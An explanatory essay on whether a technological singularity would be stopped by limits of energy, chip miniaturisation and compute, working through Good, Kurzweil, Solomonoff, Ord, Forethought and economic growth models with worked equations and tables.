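# Does a technological singularity require ever more energy and hardware? Power supply, chip miniaturisation and the limits of computing

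## What do critics mean when they say a singularity ignores energy and atoms?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology advances too fast for people to predict or control. Most versions of the idea involve artificial intelligence (AI). Once AI systems can design AI systems, each generation helps to build a better one, and progress speeds up. This acceleration is usually called an intelligence explosion. A technological singularity need not be a finite-time singularity, the stricter mathematical sense of the word, in which a quantity reaches infinity in a finite time.

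Critics object that computers are physical objects that use energy and whose parts cannot shrink below the size of an atom, so any runaway improvement has to stop. Defenders answer that earlier technologies also reached limits, that engineers got past them by changing the technology, and that a superhuman intelligence would do the same faster. The dispute is hard to judge because "it ignores physics" can be a claim about the laws of nature, the chips on sale today, or the time it takes to build a power station.

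### What Good, Vinge and Kurzweil assumed about hardware

The phrase "intelligence explosion" comes from the British mathematician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

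That argument concerns design alone, but elsewhere in the paper Good discussed equipment at length. He expected the first machine to be extremely expensive, since simulating a whole brain at ten dollars per artificial neuron would cost about a hundred billion dollars. He expected great advances in "microminiaturization" by 1980. Because the brain does so much in parallel, he thought the machine would probably need to be "ultraparallel", perhaps with tiny radio transmitters linking its artificial neurons. He declined to discuss particular components, but noted that very cold (cryogenic) circuits use little power, which would be valuable. Later machines would be designed by other machines, and he wrote that he was in no position to guess what principles those designers would use.

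Three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had imagined people teaching such a machine its own construction and asking it for a "far more economical and larger machine". A more economical machine gets more out of each unit of energy or money, but a larger one needs more equipment. In an endnote, he also raised a limit on component size in brains, suggesting that the human neuron may already be as small as it can be without too much noise in its signals, and the head about as large as a body can carry.

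Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, did much to popularise the term "singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he expected greater-than-human intelligence to emerge between 2005 and 2030, after which still more intelligent entities would follow at ever shorter intervals. He listed four routes to it: computers, computer networks, close links between people and computers, and biology. Three of the four depended largely on better hardware, and he based his date mostly on how steadily hardware had improved until then.

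Vinge, one of the main proponents of the singularity, also described how it might fail to happen. At a workshop in 1992, some participants estimated that the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's computing power. Others suspected that single neurons do far more than most people supposed, which could make the gap a factor of ten billion. In that case, Vinge wrote, hardware might level off in the early 2000s and the singularity might never come. Critics reach the same conclusion, but Vinge attributed the levelling off to the difficulty of automating ever more complex chip design, and he mentioned neither energy nor atoms.

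The best-known version of the idea comes from the American inventor Ray Kurzweil. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) describes a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. Growth in his version is exponential, with rates that "will still be finite" but so extreme that they look vertical. He wrote that by the end of this century, the nonbiological part of human intelligence would be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than unaided human intelligence. A claimed increase of 24 orders of magnitude needs some account of the physics.

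Kurzweil's book has sections on the limits of computation, on powering the singularity, and on the objection that exponential trends do not last. In an emailed reply that Washington Monthly printed, he wrote that nobody may extend a trend without showing that it will not level off, and that he had analysed the limits of matter for that reason. His conclusions about physical limits may be wrong, but he did not ignore them. The criticism applies better to *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), in which the roboticist Hans Moravec simply assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies how far engineers can miniaturise computers.

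### An identity for effective compute

The standard unit for AI computation is the FLOP, one floating-point operation: a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers stored to a stated precision. FLOP/s is a rate, the number of such steps each second. FLOP per joule measures the energy efficiency of hardware. (A joule is a unit of energy, and a watt is one joule per second.)

Raw operations do not tell the full story, because better software can get the same result from fewer of them. Effective compute corrects for this. It is physical computation multiplied by the gain from better software since some fixed starting date. If a new training method reaches the old result with a tenth of the arithmetic, effective compute has risen tenfold on the same machines. The following identity then holds:

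**effective compute per second = power (watts) × hardware efficiency (FLOP per joule) × software efficiency × share of time in use**

Suppose a data centre draws 100 megawatts, and that this never changes. The other numbers below are round ones chosen for the arithmetic.

| Factor | At the start | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 10⁸ watts | 10⁸ watts | none |
| Hardware efficiency | 10¹² FLOP per joule | 10¹³ FLOP per joule | × 10 |
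| Software efficiency | 1 | 100 | × 100 |
| Share of time in use | 0.4 | 0.6 | × 1.5 |
| Effective compute per second | 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 6 × 10²² FLOP | × 1,500 |

Effective compute has grown more than a thousandfold with no increase in power use. Getting the same gain from power alone would take 150 gigawatts, the output of 150 large power stations.

The identity is true by definition, so it cannot settle the dispute, but it does show which terms an objection must address. The share of time in use cannot exceed one, so raising it can increase effective compute by a factor of 2.5 at most in this example. Power reflects the number of machines as well as the electricity they use, since a thousand chips of a thousand watts each together draw a megawatt. To show that effective compute must stop growing, a critic has to argue that power, hardware efficiency and software efficiency will all stop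 growing. A critic who claims instead that a singularity needs ever more energy has to argue that the two efficiencies will reach their limits before power does.

### The argument from energy

Christopher Baird, a physicist at West Texas A&M University, made the general case against a singularity on physical grounds. Baird (2013), in *When will the technological singularity occur*, wrote that every pattern of growth in the real world meets a limit in the end. No generator will ever create energy out of nothing, and a society can devote only so much time, money and energy to any project. Baird did not lay the argument out in steps. Applied to AI, it would run like this:

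1. An intelligence explosion needs effective compute to keep growing by many orders of magnitude.
2. Gains in hardware efficiency and software efficiency run out.
3. After that, effective compute can grow only if power grows.
4. The power that a society can supply is limited.
5. So the explosion stops, and it stops before it amounts to a singularity.

The identity guarantees the third step, but the premises don't justify the word "before" in the last one. Premises 1 to 4 imply that growth ends at some level, which could be twice human ability or a trillion times it. Baird could pass over this because he took a singularity to be an event in which technological advances become "essentially infinite", and any limit would rule that out. Kurzweil's growth rates are finite, and Good's machine only has to outdo every human designer, so a critic of either has to say how high the limit is.

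A rough calculation suggests that energy is a strong objection to Kurzweil's end-of-century figure of a trillion trillion, but hardly affects the start of an intelligence explosion. A human brain runs on about 12 watts. If machines were no more efficient than brains, and if "more powerful" meant "doing more computation", Kurzweil's figure would require about 10²⁵ watts, some three per cent of the Sun's entire output. Good thought it fairly probable that, if people could build a machine of ordinary human ability, one costing twice as much would be ultraintelligent. If double the cost means double the computation, that machine would need about 24 watts on the same assumptions.

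### The argument from atoms

Baird's essay has no premise about the size of components. For that, the clearest popular source is *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where the risks of AI are a regular topic. Its author, who has a doctorate in computational neuroscience, starts from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. (A transistor is the tiny electrical switch from which engineers build chips.) With the role of atoms made explicit, the argument is:

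1. AI has advanced because processing power has grown.
2. Processing power has grown because manufacturers have made transistors smaller.
3. Transistors consist of atoms, so they cannot shrink for ever, and they are already close to the limit.
4. So processing power will soon stop growing quickly.
5. So AI will not advance far beyond the human level.

The post's evidence for the third premise is second-hand. It cites a 2015 remark by Intel's chief executive that doublings were taking closer to two and a half years, and a sentence from Wikipedia saying that transistor scaling had reached its physical limits. But the argument depends mainly on the second and fifth steps. Shrinking transistors is one way to raise hardware efficiency, and whether it is the only way is a question for engineers. The fifth step also requires software efficiency to stop improving.

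The author also tried to address software, arguing that algorithms improve most in their early years, as sorting methods did between 1956 and 1959, and that nobody will ever train a billion parameters with a single subtraction. The author added that data also run short, so faster training would only deliver the same models sooner. In the comments under the post, though, the author called the point about algorithms the weakest one and noted that the brain runs on 12 watts while AI companies fill server farms, so "somewhere there must be huge efficiency gains". This concession also weakens the argument about atoms. Brains are made of atoms too, so if they can support human thought on 12 watts, the size of atoms cannot by itself limit computing to the efficiency of present AI systems. People may still never learn to build anything comparable, or may take a very long time to do so.

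Earlier critics made versions of both arguments. In 2008 Jeff Hawkins, the inventor of the PalmPilot, said that a self-improving computer would still run into limits on how big and fast computers can be, and would only reach them sooner. Theodore Modis, a physicist who studies forecasting, objected to the shape of Kurzweil's curves. He argued that natural growth that looks exponential always turns out to follow an S-curve, which starts slowly, steepens and then flattens. He thought Moore's law was already nearing its end.

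### The reply

Kurzweil accepted most of this. Kurzweil (2007) discussed the standard example of rabbits in Australia, which multiply until they have eaten all the foliage, and agreed that any particular technology stops giving exponential growth when it reaches its limit. In computing, he said, an approaching limit creates pressure for research that produces the next technology. Vacuum tubes shrank until they could shrink no further, and then transistors replaced them. Whether anything can replace silicon transistors in the same way is a question about particular devices. Kurzweil therefore described the long exponential as a chain of S-curves, and he gave the same answer to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who had accused him of choosing his data points to fit. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he added that his forecast did not depend only on transistors continuing to shrink.

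In the 2007 talk, Kurzweil granted that matter and energy set final limits on computing but called them "not very limiting". As an example, he projected that a cubic inch of carbon nanotube circuitry, which nobody had built, would have 100 billion times the computing power needed to simulate a brain.

The other half of the reply predates Kurzweil. In his 1962 essay, Good expected the machines to take on all the hardest problems of science, with "giant strides every month" in fields such as medicine. If greater intelligence improves many fields at once, then materials, energy supply and chip design advance together, and a limit in one of them matters less. Crooked Timber's *Singularity draft review* (2005) reported Kurzweil's version of this argument: slow cars will not matter if people can upload their minds and travel at the speed of light. The reviewer found much of it unconvincing and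 gave biotechnology as an example.

In premises, the reply is:

1. The limits that stopped earlier computing technologies belonged to those technologies, and a different technology took over each time.
2. Physics does set final limits on computing, but they lie far above present machines.
3. An intelligence greater than the human kind would speed up work in many fields at once, including chips, energy and software.
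4. So the limits of today's chips and power supply need not stop an intelligence explosion before it becomes a singularity.

The conclusion says "need not", which is much weaker than "will not". It is enough to rebut someone who claims that physics rules a singularity out, and it gives nobody a reason to expect one. The premises also differ in standing. Physicists can check the second by calculation. The first is a generalisation from a handful of cases, and the third is a conjecture about something that has never existed. (Whether anyone may rest an argument on inventions that nobody has made is a separate question of method.)

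Critics' answers to the first and third premises both concern time. Modis (2011), in *There Will Be No Singularity*, accepted that one technology's S-curve can take over from another's, but said that periods of slow growth lie between them. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* predicted that AI would produce plenty of good hypotheses, but that testing them in the real world would remain slow, manual work.

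### Three kinds of limit

Baird divided limits into fundamental ones, such as the speed of light, and limits of resources. A skyscraper of solid gold reaching to the Moon would use up all the gold in the Earth's crust. A bridge from New York to Paris is physically possible and the raw materials exist, but no country could afford it. This division leaves out the limits of particular technologies, which some of his own evidence concerns. He pointed out that the record speed for an aeroplane had not risen in 37 years. Because those aeroplanes flew far below the speed of light, the record is evidence about aircraft and what people will pay for, but very little about physical law.

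In the dispute over AI, critics make a different claim depending on whether they mean the limits set by physical law, by present technology or by the speed of construction.

| Kind of limit | What the energy argument claims | What the atomic argument claims | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical law | A joule can pay for only so much computation, whatever the machine | No working component can be smaller than an atom | A calculation showing that the ceiling lies above what a singularity needs |
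| Present technology | Today's chips use too much energy for each operation | Silicon transistors have little room left to shrink | A different kind of device, or better software |
| Speed of construction | Power stations and grids take years to build | New kinds of chip take years to develop and need new factories | Evidence that progress can run on existing machines, or that building can go much faster |

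The critics are almost certainly right that physical law limits growth, but this may not rule out a singularity. Nobody in the debate thinks that growth continues for ever. The forum post's author admitted that a limit which AI meets only after using up the resources of the universe would come "a bit too late for us", and placed the real limit within about a factor of ten of human knowledge. One commenter agreed that the curve would flatten, but expected this to happen far above the human level. They disagree about where growth stops, and the fact that exponential growth must end does not settle that.

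If the critique is about present technology, it may well be right about silicon, but its conclusion holds only until someone builds a replacement or finds a way to do more with existing chips. Kurzweil's reply best fits this version of the critique.

If the critique is about how long construction takes, it can rule out a singularity without limiting how far technology eventually advances, because a singularity is by definition rapid. If every better AI system had to wait for a new factory and a new power station, technology might eventually reach the same level, but it would take decades, and people would have time to see it coming. Pointing to a long series of past technologies does not answer this objection, since each of them also took years to arrive. A defender of the singularity would have to show either that AI can shorten those years or that the early rounds of improvement need no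 new construction.

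## Does the mathematics of a singularity require hardware to keep growing?

Researchers have been writing equations for an intelligence explosion since the 1980s. Some describe improvements in the chips themselves, so they fail if chips stop improving. Others produce the same acceleration with a fixed stock of chips and no increase in electrical power. Most are variants of one short formula that has no term for energy or hardware.

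### How growth can reach infinity on a definite date

Let A be the capability of AI systems on some scale, and let dA/dt be the rate at which A rises. The usual formula is:

**dA/dt = kA^r**

The constant k sets the pace, and the exponent r sets how strongly present capability speeds up further progress. If r is 0, A gains the same amount every year. Between 0 and 1, the yearly gains get bigger but the percentage growth rate falls. At 1, the percentage rate stays constant, which is ordinary exponential growth. Above 1, the percentage rate rises as A grows, and A reaches infinity on a definite date, which is called a finite-time singularity.

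For r = 2 the solution is A(t) = A₀ / (1 − kA₀t), where A₀ is the starting value. A grows without limit as t approaches 1/(kA₀), where the denominator reaches zero. If A starts at 1 and k is 0.1, growth begins at 10 per cent a year and A becomes infinite after ten years.

| Years | A if r = 1 | A if r = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 7.5 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 8.75 | 2.40 | 8 |
| 9.9 | 2.69 | 100 |
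| 9.99 | 2.72 | 1,000 |

With r = 2, the first doubling takes five years, the second two and a half, and the third one and a quarter, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years. The exponential also starts at 10 per cent a year, but each doubling takes nearly seven years.

For any r above 1, growth reaches infinity at t = A₀^(1−r) / (k(r − 1)). Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, give the same expression as the latest possible date when growth is at least as fast as the growth formula predicts. From the same starting point, lowering the exponent from 1.1 to 1.01 moves the infinity from a hundred years away to a thousand. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found that as the exponent falls towards 1, the singularity moves further into the future but never disappears. A finite-time singularity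 can therefore take centuries to arrive, and people could see it coming during that time.

Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found few if any writers who thought infinite progress plausible. He compared the infinities in these equations to those in Newton's theory of gravity, which mark where the theory stops applying but do not discredit it elsewhere. Several authors have fitted one such equation, which reaches infinity on a specific date, to the history of human population. The fit was good until about 1970, when growth fell below the curve.

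### Faster chips that design faster chips

The earliest of these models concerns hardware. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, considered what would happen once machines as able as human computer scientists joined the work of improving computers. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, reduces Solomonoff's idea to a series. Suppose that chips double in speed every two years, and that each doubling takes a fixed amount of research. Once AI systems running on those chips do the research, doubling the speed of the chips also doubles the speed of the researchers. The first doubling takes two years, the next one year, and the next six months:

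**2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years**

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. In a 1996 mailing-list post, Yudkowsky gave the same figure and concluded that "all you need is recursive Moore's Law".

Solomonoff's own version has two linked equations. Let c be the size of the computer science community, including both people and machines, measured so that the human community equals 1. Let x be the computing power a dollar buys, which also starts at 1, and let R be the rate of spending on AI.

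- dc/dt = Rx. Spending buys more artificial researchers, and cheaper computing makes each dollar go further.
- d(ln x)/dt = ac. The larger the community, the faster computing gets cheaper. Solomonoff set the constant a so that the human community alone would halve the cost every four years.

Together they give dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R. The growth rate depends on c², as in the r = 2 case, so c reaches infinity in a finite time. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community. Solomonoff calculated that c would become infinite in 4.62 years at that level of spending, 11.11 years with a tenth of it, and 21.51 years with a hundredth. (Solving the equation exactly gives 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4 years.) Spending a hundred times less makes the wait less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from computing getting cheaper.

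Solomonoff acknowledged that infinities in science usually mean the equations have broken down, and wrote that the critical part of his was the continued fall in the cost of computing. That fall had depended on a series of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to large-scale integrated circuits. He thought technologies already in view could supply several more orders of magnitude of improvement, but beyond those, he wrote, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past". Leitl (1996), replying in the same mailing-list thread as Yudkowsky's post, wrote that computing was already in its "saturation zone" and would hit the limits of photolithography, the process that prints circuits onto silicon with light. Further progress would then have to wait for nanotechnology.

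In a 1999 note, Moravec conceded that his first assumption, that each addition to knowledge multiplies computing power, was too optimistic, because new inventions often make old ones obsolete. He then let computing power grow only as the square of knowledge, and still got a singularity. When he made computing power merely proportional to knowledge, he got exponential growth instead. He used the square because each computer improves in proportion to knowledge and the number of computers grows in the same proportion. This version of the singularity therefore requires the number of computers to keep growing, since with a fixed number, growth is only exponential.

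In the four-year series, too, chips need not double in speed each round. Suppose that the second generation of chips is 4 times as fast as the first, the third 9 times and the tenth 100 times. The rounds then take 1, ¼, ⅑ and so on of the first round's time, and all of them together take about 1.64 times as long as the first. If the generations are only 2, 3 and 10 times as fast, the series is 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, which grows without limit. The threshold for a finite total lies just above this second case, so chips can improve much more slowly than Moore's law and still produce a singularity. They do have to keep improving for ever, so critics who say that chips will stop improving have a good objection to all these models.

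### The same acceleration on fixed chips

In *Re: Hans Moravec*, a mailing-list exchange from 1999, Hal Finney objected that research has diminishing returns, and that coordinating ever more computers and people wastes effort. Another participant complained that such equations try to reinvent fifty years of economic research on growth. Economists had indeed built both of Finney's losses into their models. One from 1995, by the economist Charles Jones, is the starting point for several recent models of AI progress:

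**dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)**

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated work, since twice as many researchers at the same time produce less than twice the progress. The exponent β, which is above 0, allows for ideas getting harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. If the number of researchers stays fixed, the percentage growth rate of A falls over time.

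AI changes what L is. Let A now be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research work the software gets from a given amount of computation, and let C be the compute available for research. The research workforce is then L = C × A. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives:

**dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)**

This has the same form as dA/dt = kA^r, with k = δC^λ and r = 1 + λ − β, so r is above 1 whenever λ is greater than β. C can stay constant, with the same chips drawing the same power. Better software lets those chips run more AI researchers, and the extra researchers improve the software.

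In an illustrative case, A starts at 1, k is 0.5 per year and λ is 0.8. If β is 0.5, the exponent is 1.3, and A rises about a hundredfold in five years and reaches infinity after 6.7. If β is 1, the exponent is 0.8, and A rises less than eightfold in five years while its percentage growth rate keeps falling. Doubling the number of chips at the outset multiplies k by about 1.74, so in the first case A reaches infinity after 3.8 years instead of 6.7. The extra chips speed up growth in both cases, but only λ and β determine whether the percentage growth rate rises or falls over time. Published estimates disagree on whether λ exceeds β in AI research.

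The equation leaves out human researchers and the experiments that AI research needs, which also use chips. Ord adds that A measures efficiency, so the equation describes a growing number of equally able workers, and he would rather call it a "labour explosion". He treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent.

Jafari and colleagues argue that physical limits on power and bandwidth can be enough to rule out a finite-time singularity. Their argument works if limited power also limits how fast capability can rise, because a quantity with a maximum speed of growth cannot become infinite in a finite time. This does not contradict the fixed-chip equation, which assumes no limit on how much research can be done per joule. That assumption must eventually fail, but it may be close enough to the truth for many rounds of improvement.

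### Improvement comes in rounds

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous. Real AI systems improve in steps: one system does some research, a company uses the results to build a successor, and the successor goes to work. Generation time is the time that one such round takes. Ord showed that including it makes a finite-time singularity much harder to get. His argument runs as follows:

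1. A starts at a finite level, and each round adds a finite amount, so A is still finite after any finite number of rounds.
2. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date.
3. So if generation time has a minimum, A is finite on every date, however much each round adds.
4. To reach infinity by a certain date, infinitely many rounds have to finish before it. This can happen only if generation times shrink towards zero so fast that they add up to a finite total.
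5. A must also grow past every finite level during those rounds.

Ord proved that the conditions in steps 4 and 5 are sufficient as well as necessary. He calls the condition on time the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve fitting infinitely many steps into a finite time.

Suppose A starts at 2 and each yearly round adds A² to it. A goes from 2 to 6, then 42, then 1,806, then 3,263,442. This is far faster than any exponential, but A is finite in every year. If A instead grows continuously from the same start, following dA/dt = A², it reaches infinity after six months.

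A singularity requires the rounds to shorten fast enough that their total length is finite. If the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on, the first million rounds take only about 14 years, but the total grows without limit, so there is no singularity. Ord points out that this holds even if each round multiplies A by 2^A. If the nth round instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, a singularity arrives after about a century, even if that round adds only 1/n to A. The series attributed to Solomonoff meets the Zeno condition because each round takes half as long as the one before, but it no longer meets it if the halving stops.

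This makes evidence of a coming singularity hard to interpret. In the example with yearly rounds, the doubling time of A shrinks towards zero even though every round still takes a year. Growth of 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after would also be faster than exponential, but if the pattern continued, A would still be finite on every date.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. The rounds of improvement he lists take anywhere from decades to seconds. Replacing extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns on present chips, would take decades. Developing a better way to do pretraining, the long first stage of training a model, takes months. An AI system can redesign its own scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and instructions, in seconds. But a scaffold is a small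 part of what makes an AI system good at research, so repeatedly redesigning it without changing the model would soon stop helping. Ord's doubt about near-zero generation times is a judgement about engineering, and his theorem does not depend on it.

If generation time does have a floor, and each round multiplies A by about the same factor, Ord expects growth to go through four phases:

- People do the research, and A grows exponentially at today's pace.
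- AI systems take over more of the research and generation time falls, so growth is faster than exponential.
- Generation time reaches its floor, and A grows exponentially again at a much higher rate.
- A approaches some ceiling and levels off.

### What could stop the growth of A

Ord lists several possible ceilings, and only some of them involve energy or chips:

- **Intelligence itself.** Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments and could not predict some chaotic systems.
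- **Resources.** The Solar System has one star out of about 200 billion in the galaxy, and spreading to others is slow.
- **The kind of hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows.
- **The kind of algorithm.** The best possible neural network may be far below the best use of the same compute.
- **Training data.** Much knowledge, especially what people never put into words, may be missing from it.
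- **The first system.** Its own weaknesses may stall progress before it gets near any other ceiling.

Sandberg argues that exponential growth in physical resources has to stop. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume of space a civilisation can reach grows at most as the cube of time, and an exponential always overtakes a cube eventually. He considers it less obvious that knowledge has an upper limit.

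Kurzweil himself doubted the infinities. In a 2003 discussion with Vinge and Moravec, he said it was hard to explain how anyone could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world". He preferred the equation dA/dt = kA log A, which gives double exponential growth: the logarithm of A grows exponentially, but A stays finite at every date. He reasoned that a network with more users serves more people, but its value to each of them rises only as the logarithm of their number. In the epilogue to *The Singularity Is Near*, he wrote that intelligence could ultimately exceed every finite level if it learned to create and colonise other universes.

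Ord explains that some infinities are harmless because they come from the choice of scale. A machine that fails on one task in a thousand completes about a thousand tasks between failures. If it became perfectly reliable, that number would be infinite, but its success rate would have risen only from 99.9 to 100 per cent.

Sandberg describes a model of growing cities with the same structure as Kurzweil's chain of S-curves. A city grows faster than exponentially until resources run short, then collapses unless an innovation lifts the limit. Because the city is larger each time, it hits the next limit sooner, so innovations have to arrive at ever shorter intervals and the historical pace of replacing technologies would not be enough.

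### A worked example with both kinds of limit

Take the series 2 + 1 + ½ + … and add two limits. No round can take less than three months, and chips have room for only 21.5 more doublings. (That is roughly what thermodynamics leaves for conventional chips, measured in computation per joule.)

The first four doublings take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ = 3.75 years and make chips 16 times as good as at the start. From then on, each doubling takes three months, so chips improve sixteenfold every year. The remaining 17.5 doublings take about 4.4 years. Growth ends after about 8 years, with chips three million times as good as at the start.

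| Shortest possible round | Time to complete 21.5 doublings |
|---|---|
| No minimum | just under 4 years |
| 3 months | 8.1 years |
| 1 year | 22.5 years |
| 2 years (no speed-up at all) | 43 years |

Limits therefore do not rule out a singularity. In the three-month case, growth stays within both limits and nothing becomes infinite, but a three-million-fold improvement in eight years could still be too fast for people to predict or control. Ord similarly points out that if AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace.

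A critic should emphasise the minimum length of a round rather than the ceiling. The ceiling is the same in every row of the table, while changing the minimum moves the outcome from four years to 43. A three-month minimum looks far too short for chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill, estimates that it would take "many months" to fit new technology into chip factories and print a stock of new chips. With a one-year minimum, the same improvement takes more than two decades. Each round in the example needs new chips but no additional power, because each doubling gets twice as much computation from a joule.

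### Which explosions need new chips or new power

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, improves chip technology, or produces more chips. They expect AI to automate the loops in that order, so they describe three kinds of explosion, driven by the first loop, the first two, or all three. Progress accelerates if doubling the inputs to research more than doubles its output. The probabilities below are their rough estimates of the chance that this would happen. These estimates exclude human obstacles such as regulation and war, so the overall chances are lower.

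| Type | Longest delay | Chance that progress accelerates | New chips? | More power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software explosion | About 3 months to train a new model | About 50% | No | No |
| Chip-technology explosion | Many months to get new chips from existing factories | About 75% | Yes, better ones | Not necessarily |
| Full-stack explosion | Years to build new factories | About 90% | Yes, better and many more | Yes |

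The last two columns follow from the definitions. A software explosion uses existing chips. In a chip-technology explosion, better chips can replace old ones in the same data centres, so computation can rise while power stays level. In a full-stack explosion, AI systems and robots mine the materials and build and run the factories. The much larger stock of chips then needs more electricity unless efficiency rises just as fast.

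They estimate that the chip-technology loop has about a 65 per cent chance of accelerating on its own, and the chip-production loop about 80 per cent. For chip production, they argue that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, as long as resources hold out. If the robots also improve even slightly, doubling their number more than doubles what they can build. The fixed-chip equation also shows why extra loops help. If compute C rises in proportion to A, the research workforce grows as A², and the exponent becomes 1 + 2λ − β. Progress then accelerates whenever β is less than 2λ, which is a much easier condition to meet than with fixed chips.

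A software explosion is thus the fastest kind but the least likely to accelerate, while a full-stack explosion is the most likely to accelerate but has to wait for factories to be built. Forethought describes three scenarios. In the rapid one, a software explosion raises effective compute by six orders of magnitude or more within months, and the resulting AI finds ways to make chips and build factories with less delay. In the bumpy one, the software explosion slows after about three orders of magnitude, and the hardware feedback loops start up slowly afterwards. In the gradual one, the feedback from software and chip technology together is too weak to accelerate progress, and a full-stack explosion starts at about the pace of AI progress between 2020 and 2024. In the bumpy and gradual scenarios, AI far beyond human ability arrives only after long delays and a large expansion of industry.

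## Could software alone drive an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips?

If a software explosion is possible, energy and atoms may limit how far AI eventually advances, but they cannot prevent the early rounds of improvement. The fixed-chip equation predicts a software explosion whenever λ exceeds β, but it leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments.

### Why AI research uses so much compute

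Researchers can rarely tell by reasoning alone whether a new training method is better, so they usually train one model with the change and one without it, and compare them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of how OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used its research and development compute in 2024. The estimate, by Epoch AI, an institute that collects data on AI, is that about 90 per cent went on experiments and 10 per cent on the final training of released models.

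In a software-only intelligence explosion, the number of AI researchers would grow while the number of chips stayed the same. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least several million of them. Such companies now employ a few thousand people in research. With a thousand times as many researchers and the same chips, each researcher could run at most a thousandth as many experiments. The actual number would be lower, because chips running AI researchers can't also run experiments.

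A larger workforce can partly make up for this. It can discard weak ideas before testing them, design each test more carefully, and start with small models. How far a software explosion could go depends on how well extra thought can replace extra experiments.

### Two very different bottlenecks

Economists use a production function to describe how two inputs combine. The one that appears most often in this debate has a constant elasticity of substitution, σ:

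**F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))**

F is research output, K is the compute available for experiments, and L is research labour, whether from people or AI. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters relative to labour. The elasticity σ measures how easily one input can replace the other. At σ = 0, research needs compute and labour in fixed proportions, so extra labour is useless without extra chips. At σ = 1, the formula becomes K^γ L^(1−γ). When σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips.

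Suppose K, L and F all start at 1, compute and labour have equal weights, and AI then adds unlimited labour while K stays fixed.

If σ is 0.5, both exponents equal −1, and the formula becomes F = 1 / (½·1/K + ½·1/L). With K fixed at 1, the L term approaches zero as L grows, and F approaches 1 / ½ = 2, so unlimited AI labour at most doubles research output.

If σ is 10/11, or about 0.91, the inner exponent is −1/10 and the outer one is −10. The term with L again shrinks to zero, but this now leaves (½)⁻¹⁰, or 1,024, so unlimited AI labour can raise research output about a thousandfold.

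| Research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ ≈ 0.91 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| × 10 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| × 1,000 | 2.0 | 18 | 32 | 266 |
| × 1 million | 2.0 | 109 | 1,000 | 250,000 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 1,024 | no limit | no limit |

The first two cases are both bottlenecks in the economist's sense, because whenever σ is below 1, a fixed amount of compute puts a ceiling on research output that no amount of labour can raise. With a ceiling of 2, a million AI researchers would add no more than doubling both the human staff and the chips would. With a ceiling of 1,000, a laboratory could at first do a year's research in about nine hours. Evidence that compute is a bottleneck therefore shows that the acceleration must end, but not that it will be small.

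The ceiling also depends on the weight on compute, γ, and its general formula is (1/γ)^(σ/(1−σ)). For a laboratory that spends efficiently, γ is compute's initial share of the research budget. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If research budgets split the same way, γ is two-thirds, and the ceilings fall from 2 to 1.5 and from 1,024 to about 58.

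### What laboratories' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this production function into the growth equation. They assumed an AI system that can fully replace a human researcher, and held all chips fixed. In the notation of the fixed-chip equation, growth then accelerates without end under these conditions:

- If σ is above 1, λ must exceed β, exactly as in the fixed-chip equation.
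- If σ equals 1, (1−γ)λ must exceed β, which is harder to satisfy.
- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as research advances. In that case a constant team of human researchers could produce an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

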